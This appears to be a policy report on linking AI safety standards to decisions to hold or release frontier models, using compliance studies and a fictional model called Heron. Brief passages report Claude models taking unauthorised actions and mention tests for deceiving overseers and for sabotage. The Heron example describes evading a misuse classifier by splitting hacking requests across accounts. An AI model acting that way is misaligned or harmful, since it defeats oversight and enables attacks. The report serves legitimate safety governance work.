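# How AI safety standards are tied to decisions to delay or restrict a model's release

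## What are safety standards and release decisions?

An AI safety standard specifies in writing how to test, protect or manage an AI model, and what counts as adequate. A release decision is a company's or government's choice about who may use a model and on what terms. A company can follow a safety standard fully without having settled what happens when a model falls short of it.

Safety standards and release decisions mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons for treating these models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear in them unexpectedly and escape notice. Safeguards, the measures that lower a model's risk, can fail against users who keep looking for ways around them. Models also spread because other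 people copy, steal or reproduce them. A developer that learns of a danger late may therefore have few options left.

The word "standard" is used in more than one sense. The AI Standards Hub, a British body that promotes the use of AI standards, defines a standard as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised organisation. For some writers on AI policy, a safety standard consists of a trigger and an obligation, so the standard itself requires a developer to do certain things before releasing a certain kind of model. Anderljung and colleagues lean this way, since their list of safety standards includes a protocol for deciding how a developer may deploy a model, given its assessed risk. In this report, "standard" has the narrower meaning of a technical specification, and a "release rule" is a rule fixed in advance that attaches a consequence to a test result or to a missing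 one.

### Three kinds of standard

Some standards deal only with measurement. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. If two laboratories run the same evaluation differently, their results are not comparable. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the result. Such NIST guidelines are voluntary.

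A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, shows most plainly how far such a document stops short of a decision. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results or adversarial testing of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

A performance standard sets a figure that a model must meet. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90 percent of the content sampled from a model to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. Providers must also sample each proposed source of training data, and they may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or "unhealthy". The output rule specifies no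 consequence for a service that falls below 90 percent, which presumably depends on the filing and registration procedures that the standard supports. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts amid fierce competition between Chinese developers.

A pass rate like this suits frequent, modest harms better than rare, catastrophic ones, because a model would be unsafe if one answer in ten gave usable help with a biological weapon.

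Management standards concern the organisation. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies. It requires organisations to establish roles, processes for handling risk, and a routine of continuous improvement, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify such systems (OIML, *International Standards on AI*). Coglianese and Crum (2025) made a serious case for working at this level in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that regulators should instead oversee how companies manage their own risks. The drawback of this flexibility is that a certificate covers a company's procedures and does not establish whether any particular model is fit for release.

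AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* classifies standards differently. It puts test methods and performance requirements in one category, and adds standards for terminology and for interfaces between products. For release decisions, it is better to keep methods and requirements separate, because a document like the NAAIMES guide can provide a careful test without setting a pass mark.

### The points at which someone can decide

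Developers can release a model to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, interface-based, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. Before giving any outsider access, a company also decides whether to train the model and whether to use it internally. The table shows a typical order for these decisions. "Weights" are the learned parameters that make up a trained model.

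| Decision point | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Nobody yet | The design, the choice of data and the run itself, though not the money spent |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | All access, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Trusted testers | A few selected outsiders | Access to a hosted model, but not copies of weights |
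| Restricted interface | Approved users, through servers the developer controls | Access and features, but not the outputs users have kept |
| General release | The public, through the same kind of servers | The same, with more disruption for those who rely on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Future downloads from its own site, but no existing copy |

Training is more spread out than the table suggests. A run can take several months, and Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers commonly save copies of the model along the way, which they could test before continuing. Developers still have to make some choices at the start. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that a developer who wants to keep weapons-related material out of the training data must remove it before the run, because repeating a run is very costly. Developers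 also choose early how much time to allow for testing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists, among the facts to disclose at this stage, which internal and outside groups will evaluate the model and how many weeks or months they will have.

Internal deployment carries risk even though the company can switch the model off, because thieves can take the weights before any release. Staff use models and hired testers try them well before the public does, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Anderljung and colleagues added that a company might never release a model widely, and might instead use it to develop products that it sells by other means. A rule that applies only at release would not cover such a model.

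When a developer limits a release to trusted testers, its control over the model depends largely on whether they receive the weights or only hosted access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of selected deployers on a hosted system, where the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in February 2023, it instead let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms, and Meta had no practical way to withdraw access.

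Others can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training a model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from an OpenAI model. Later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities.

One argument for widening access sooner is that users find abilities and faults that laboratory tests miss. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some abilities come to light only after a million people have the model. With gradual release, developers try to learn about these abilities and faults while they can still withdraw the model. For the same reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the legal and technical means to roll a model back at short notice, and to avoid uses in which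 a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous.

Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it can no longer control who has access to the model. It also loses its safeguards, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* separates fully open models, which come with source code and training data, from downloadable ones, where the developer withholds some components. The difference affects what researchers can learn, but it does little to make a release reversible. Releasing weights also has benefits: it makes advanced AI cheaper to access and supports academic research that makes it easier to hold developers to account.

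### If-then commitments

The Carnegie primer set out the if-then commitment, the most widely used way of linking a test to a decision. Under this commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development, as needed, until they are. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections become necessary. The delay is called a hold, and having Y in place is also the exit criterion, the condition that ends the hold.

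The primer's main example is a malicious person who wants to use a chemical or biological weapon and has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer must then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

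Nobody can conclusively test whether a model has crossed this threshold, because doing so would involve making the weapon. Evaluators therefore use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. Failing an easy task is fair evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed it. The primer therefore uses a buffer, which means safeguards are required once the evidence suggests that the model is close to having the capability, without waiting for proof that it does.

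Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't expect them at all can agree on the same commitment. The sceptics expect models to stay below the threshold, in which case the commitment should require little more than some testing.

The primer acknowledged several weaknesses. No evaluation can fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who think the danger is great and close will find the scheme too lax. Others doubt that anyone can weigh the drawbacks and benefits of a new technology in advance. The scheme also fits poorly with harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single threshold to watch. Open weights may need a separate judgement, since a risk could be large enough to justify safeguards on a hosted model but too small to justify giving up the benefits of an open one.

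### Where the idea came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in 2023, with contributors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It called for processes for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that standards help "only insofar as they are complied with". They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed fines as well as licences for deploying, and perhaps for developing, the riskiest models. They also warned that rules made too early could become fixed too soon and burden small firms.

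Their paper contained an early sketch of a release rule, in four tiers:

- If severe risk is extremely unlikely, the model needs no additional restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors the model, for perhaps twelve months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model with measures such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training and bans on certain applications. The paper's example is an assistant that can help design vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape them.
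- If severe risks remain that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, the developer does not deploy the model, secures it against theft and considers deleting it.

The tier for uncertain cases deserves notice, because it treats a lack of knowledge as a reason for restriction in its own right.

Companies began to publish their own versions in late 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had worked on the idea that year under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic's policy of that name defined a ladder of safety levels, modelled loosely on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.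 Google DeepMind's first framework named thresholds but left the matching safeguards to case-by-case judgement. It also allowed the company to use "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, instead of putting a model on hold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that all three policies centred on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights, and safeguards on deployment. The companies have since rewritten these policies.

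Governments took up the idea at about the same time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular mitigations at each. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the same commitments. Under the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risk below them, and set procedures for when a model reaches one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

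This promise covers development as well as release, so it goes further than many product rules. But it is voluntary, and its most important terms are loose. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". Companies also promise to assess risk before and during training only "as appropriate". A signatory may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Binding laws on the subject came separately, and the Seoul text provides no penalty for a company that releases a model above its own threshold.

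## Why does a standard with no decision attached change so little?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to hold back a model whose risk they could not keep below a threshold, but nobody gained the power to enforce that promise. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argued that promises of this kind are unreliable. Nothing compels AI laboratories to follow their own policies, so they can neglect a provision or read it loosely, and the public has no way to check. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

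- A standard describes adequate testing or protection, but does not oblige anyone to provide it.
- The cost of meeting a standard falls just before launch, when delay is most expensive.
- If nobody has fixed a consequence in advance, the developer can reinterpret the requirement once it knows the result.
- Outsiders cannot tell a standard that the developer met from one that it waived.

If all four premises hold, a standard with no decision attached will mostly affect developers when it is easy to follow. Some of the premises have more evidence than others, and the claim about timing has the least.

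### What formal standards require

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI.

Under these standards, an organisation sets criteria for judging risks, identifies and analyses the risks, and then compares the analysis with the criteria. A bad result could stop a release at this last step, called risk evaluation, but ISO 31000 leaves the outcome open. The organisation may look for ways to reduce the risk, analyse it further, keep its existing controls or take no further action. It must document the outcome and have it validated at the appropriate level. A company could apparently follow the standard and still release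 the model after a bad result.

The standards come closest to a release decision where they deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The organisation must judge whether this risk is acceptable and reduce it further if it is not. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, also calls for evaluating risk before and after safeguards are added, so that choosing safeguards and deciding to deploy are separate steps. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and ultimate responsibility for the risk rests with top management, who are usually also responsible for the launch date.

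The detailed comparison by Ziosi and colleagues excludes management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, in which risk management is only one component. Their findings therefore do not settle whether any clause of ISO/IEC 42001 bears on a model's release.

Company policies are often more concrete about decisions. Meta's policy, for example, links its risk thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. But the policies are weaker on reasons, and rarely explain why a threshold is set where it is or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches and list in advance the actions an evaluation can trigger, including strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release.

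Aviation shows how much the attached decision matters. The accepted rate for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Manufacturers take this figure seriously because they need a regulator's certificate before an airliner can carry passengers. If the figure appeared only in a voluntary guide, the standard would be just as strict, but an airline could buy an aircraft that didn't meet it.

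### What companies did with their promises

The first premise therefore holds for the risk-management standards, at least on paper. Companies might still meet voluntary requirements, and the most detailed study of whether they do covers promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

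The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

The differences between commitments are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a model. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent; its individual scores fit the lower figure.) The indicator most closely related to a release decision was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, partly because they had made these teams' assessments part of the process before launch.

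This pattern fits the conclusion that companies keep the promises that cost little or are commercially useful. It fits less well with the premise that safety costs come just before a launch. Companies pay to protect model weights all year, and they filter dangerous material out of training data early. The premise is right about testing the finished model and repairing its safeguards, which have to happen late. But a cost can probably deter a company whenever it arrives, if the company faces no consequences for avoiding it.

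The study has limits. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. Some high scores are also inflated. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. The most important limit is that the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the companies would have done without signing or under a binding rule.

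The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by November 2025, and that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a policy. Writing a policy is much easier than delaying a model, so the missing policies are a poor sign for the harder promises in the same text.

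### How a requirement can change after the fact

Even a company that publishes a policy can leave its key terms open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The study scored only the written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. The criteria are also demanding, and they come from a framework that researchers at SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped to write.

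All 12 policies scored below 25 percent for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk the company will accept. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, so a company can decide what "severe" means after it has seen the test results.

Companies can also change the text of their standards. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework included a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but Anthropic published its reasoning at length when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

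Some revisions are sensible, since a company's first attempt at a threshold may be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues present evidence that companies could rewrite a requirement because a model had failed it, and that outsiders would struggle to tell such a rewrite from an honest correction. They do not show that any company has done this. Ten of the 12 policies earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to proceed, but the criteria used in those decisions are weaker.

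### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google appeared to have broken promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Google had also agreed in October 2023 to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which calls for public reports on what advanced systems can do.

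On 2 April, Google told reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the model card later.

Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the public got access to the model. In it, the company said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. TIME reported that it described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements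 in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company said it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been among the outside testers. Google had not answered when reporters asked in April whether the institute was one of them.

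Google and its critics could both claim to be reading the promises correctly because they disagreed about when a report was due. If a release is only experimental, a company can say that the full report is not yet due, even though anyone can use the model. To close this gap, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. OpenAI avoided a similar obligation that spring when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". A rule that no model can be released to the public before its model card is published would have settled the Google dispute in advance, whatever the company called the release.

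The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is stronger evidence of a problem with disclosure than of a problem with safety. Nobody has shown that the model failed a test. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, Google concluded that the model had not crossed the company's thresholds for autonomy or for the kind of reasoning that could help a model deceive its overseers. If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time but published the documentation late.

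But for several weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the tests had not been run or the report on them was just late. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) quoted Thomas Woodside, who noted that Google's previous report on dangerous capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February. Another critic thought the short model card made it impossible to verify Google's commitments.

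Other companies have the same problem as Google. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The fourth premise is therefore well supported, though better reporting could weaken it even if the same people still decided on releases.

### How early it is to judge

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from 30 countries, found that the number of companies with frontier safety policies had more than doubled that year, to at least 12 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Governments and international bodies had also written new rules and codes, most of them in the same year. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say whether anyone would implement these effectively, or whether they would make AI safer. The compliance record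 therefore mostly covers older, vaguer promises.

The update also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. All three had voluntary policies that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. They might have acted without those policies, but the episode suggests that attaching a decision to a standard can change what companies do, even without a legal penalty.

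### Can a standard work without a release rule?

The argument so far assumes that a standard can have force only through the developer's own release decision. A defender of standards can reply that other people also read them and can put pressure on a developer in several ways.

With a standard, outsiders know what to look for, and when a company publishes its results, customers, investors and regulators can draw their own conclusions. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat users' rights. Interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups indicated that campaigners could use the information in the index. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about AI releases. The compliance scores for AI show that companies readily publish what their models can do but are much less open about security. California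 now requires large developers to publish their safety policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

Concern for reputation may lead companies to publish more, but the evidence is unclear. Google published more about Gemini 2.5 Pro after each wave of criticism in April, but it had already said that more was coming, so the criticism may have changed only the timing. Google kept the model available throughout. Peer pressure may also play a part. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety policies, averaged 74 percent in the White House study, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. But the members include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write public documents, and all six were in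 the first group to sign. The comparison can't show how much each of these factors contributed to the higher scores.

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. It can judge this against a recognised standard, potentially even if the company never adopted it. A developer that expects to lose such a case has a reason to delay a release. The threat of liability is weakest for the worst harms, because a judgment comes too late to prevent a catastrophe and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

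A bank or a government department can refuse to buy a model without a certificate, and an insurer can charge more for cover or refuse it. These decisions could matter a great deal to companies that sell mainly to large organisations. They would matter less for a model kept for internal use, which has no buyers.

Neither compliance study tested the effects of liability, procurement or insurance, so the low scores they report do not show that standards fail through these channels. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are less likely than binding ones to change markets and reorganise supply chains, but they did not measure this.

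A standard changes little if nobody has to act on the result, but the developer need not be the one who acts. In liability, procurement and insurance, a judge, a buyer or an insurer makes a decision based on the standard. These routes are slower than a release rule, and they stop a launch only if the developer expects the eventual penalty to cost more than the delay.

A harder objection to the thesis is that nobody can write a release rule without a standard. Ayobami drafted such a rule for regulators to adopt. If a model reaches the third of four risk levels, the developer must reduce the real-world risk to "medium" or not deploy the model. If a model might reach the fourth level before the next round of tests, development must stop until safeguards reduce the risk. The rule takes only a few lines. Most of the work is defining the levels, for instance by specifying that a third-level model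 lets a research team advance more than twice as fast as a team without it.

Without shared definitions, the same model could trigger a pause at one company and count as safe at another. Ayobami compares this with American banking before the 2008 crisis, when banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them all the same three scenarios.

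For some risks, the standard itself is missing. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' measures against losing control of an AI system a median score of 6 percent, and found that the policies mostly describe directions for research. A rule that required "adequate" protection against this risk would have very little to refer to. Tying a consequence to a standard too soon could also lock in a poor test. Bengio and colleagues observe that the current variety of company policies may reveal which approaches work best.

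A rule can do without a pass mark if it restricts a model when evidence is missing, as the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation did in its tier for uncertain cases. Someone still has to specify which tests the developer should have run.

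## How does a test result become a decision to hold or release?

Besides choosing its tests, a developer needs eight things to link a standard to a release decision: a trigger that starts the tests, a required body of evidence, a release rule, a named decision-maker who acts on the results, a default for missing evidence, a procedure for exceptions, an exit criterion, and monitoring that can reopen the decision. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) covers some of these in a template for a hypothetical developer, with blanks for a company to fill in.

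The example throughout is Heron, a fictional model that writes software and can work alone for days at a time. Its developer wants to release it to the public on 15 June. All figures about Heron are also invented.

### What starts the assessment

A trigger is an event that obliges the developer to begin a full assessment. It can be a date, an amount of extra training, an early test result or an incident. For example, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company required itself to run a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after a model's main training.

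Heron's developer tests each saved copy of the model on 20 simulated company networks and begins the assessment if a copy breaks into at least five. This trigger leaves a margin, because the developer puts the danger threshold at 12 networks. In April a copy breaks into seven, so the assessment begins. Without the trigger, the assessment might begin only when someone set a launch date, after staff had already used the model for weeks.

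Doubt about a model's capabilities can also trigger a decision about its release. In August 2026, OpenAI had expert opinions and a few days of test results on Astra, an unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level under its policy.

Some triggers are hard to define. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and one way to meet it is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. The doubling must also plausibly come from automated research rather than, for example,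 from hiring more people. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, on the tests of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner noted, but a threshold that depends on a company's rate of progress does not identify which model to hold.

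An outside reviewer may also read the evidence differently from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from Anthropic, which kept the right to redact non-public information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If a threshold is meant to give early warning, a difference of a few months in judging when a model crossed it matters even when nobody thinks the model was dangerous.

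### What evidence the decision needs

Once an assessment starts, the developer needs a list of what the decision-maker must see, and it should write that list before anyone knows the results. Heron's list has four items:

- a full test of its hacking ability, on a copy that does not refuse dangerous requests
- a 300-hour attempt by outside testers to get past its misuse classifier, the program that screens requests and answers
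- a test of whether the company's monitoring notices harmful work hidden among ordinary tasks
- an outside review of the security around the model's weights

Without such a list, a company could run many tests and present only the ones that went well. Stelling and colleagues used a framework that pairs each measurable sign of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the sign of risk reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. For Heron, the number of networks is the sign of risk, and the hours that the classifier withstands attack are one measure of the safeguards.

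Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests in October 2024 because tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold requires. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Its objections to fixed tests are fair, but the new approach gives the company more room to choose its evidence after it has seen the results.

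Heron breaks into 15 of the 20 networks, which is above the cyber threshold of 12. The monitoring works as intended. But 40 hours into the attack on the classifier, one team of testers finds that it can get a hacking job past the classifier by splitting it into harmless-looking requests and sending them from several accounts. The method works against almost any target, and Heron fails this safeguard test.

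### Who decides, and by what rule

The developer wrote Heron's release rule before it began the assessment:

| Heron's hacking ability | Safeguard evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | Not needed for release | General release |
| At or near the threshold | Complete, with every test passed | General release |
| At or near the threshold | Any test failed or missing | Hold |
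| Unknown | Any | Same as at or near the threshold |

Heron falls in the third row. Without the rule, the launch team could argue that the attack needed skilled testers, that a rival's model is probably just as capable, or that a fix is only a month away. Each argument may be correct, but the people making it already know they need a decision to release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar rule before it was rewritten in February 2026. It allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. If Anthropic couldn't immediately install the stronger safeguards a model needed, a less strict provision required the company to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime. That wording left open whether Anthropic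 would have to take a model already in use offline.

A rule also needs someone with the authority to apply it, because test results are often ambiguous. Without such a person, testers might report a serious problem to a meeting where no one could stop the launch. Heron's developer gives this authority to its chief risk officer, who blocks the release on 12 June. The officer's pay does not depend on launch dates, and the chief executive can overrule her only with the written agreement of a board committee. An officer who loses nothing from a delay may be too ready to order one, which is a reason to allow this appeal.

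On the same day, the review of weight security has not arrived. The release rule treats a missing result as a failure, so Heron would have stayed on hold even if the classifier had passed. Without this default, a developer would do better by skipping a test than by running it and failing. However, the default lets a slow reviewer delay the launch, and it may tempt companies to hire quick, undemanding reviewers. Heron's developer therefore names a replacement reviewer in advance and must give reviewers access at least four weeks before the decision.

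Real companies have had milder problems with late evidence. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had once finished evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, and the extra days had allowed better testing. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The reason is sensible, but missing the deadline led to a longer one rather than a restriction.

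Anthropic handled later doubts more strictly. It had trouble confidently ruling out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating AI research, so it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. This commitment did not require Anthropic to hold a model.

### Exceptions, exits and second looks

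In late June the developer's security team asks to use Heron to search the company's own servers for weaknesses, which the hold forbids. The risk officer grants an exception to six named people for 14 days, on machines with no internet connection. She records her reasons and sends a copy to the board committee.

Without a procedure for exceptions, staff might quietly ignore the rule or persuade the company to rewrite it. A rewritten rule would apply to every later model, whereas this exception expires in two weeks. Granting many exceptions can still make a rule ineffective, so the board committee needs to see how many there have been and the reasons for each.

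A hold also needs a condition for ending it that people can check. Heron's developer sets conditions for each stage of release. Thirty vetted organisations that defend computer networks can use the model once the security review is complete and the monitoring system can link related accounts. General release can follow only after eight weeks of restricted use with no serious incident, and after a new team of outside testers has spent 300 hours without finding an attack that works repeatedly. The team must be new because the developer could block the one known attack without repairing the underlying weakness. The restricted release begins in August and the general release in November.

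Without an exit criterion, engineers don't know what they have to fix, and a hold lasts until someone loses patience. In 2026, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had security exit criteria to meet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

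A developer may need to reassess a model after general release. In January a user publishes a tool that lets several copies of Heron work on one attack together, and with it the model breaks into 19 of the 20 networks. Heron's developer had decided that a rise of three or more would reopen the assessment, so it limits the most dangerous functions to vetted users while it tests again. One reason Stelling and colleagues give for continuing to check safeguards after release is that new tools and methods of attack can raise the risk from an unchanged model. If nothing could reopen the decision, the November approval would rest on evidence that no longer described how people used Heron. If the developer had released the weights, it could have reopened the assessment but not withdrawn the model.

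### How firmly do companies commit to a hold?

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison covers 12 published policies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's policy has neither.

Stelling and colleagues, writing in the same month about the same 12 companies, were less impressed and gave a median score of 18 percent. They published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Of the four areas scored, governance had the widest gap between the median score (20 percent) and the score a company would get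 by copying the best practices (75 percent).

They found that most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It is also unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. By this account, most of the companies had not clearly committed to pausing development.

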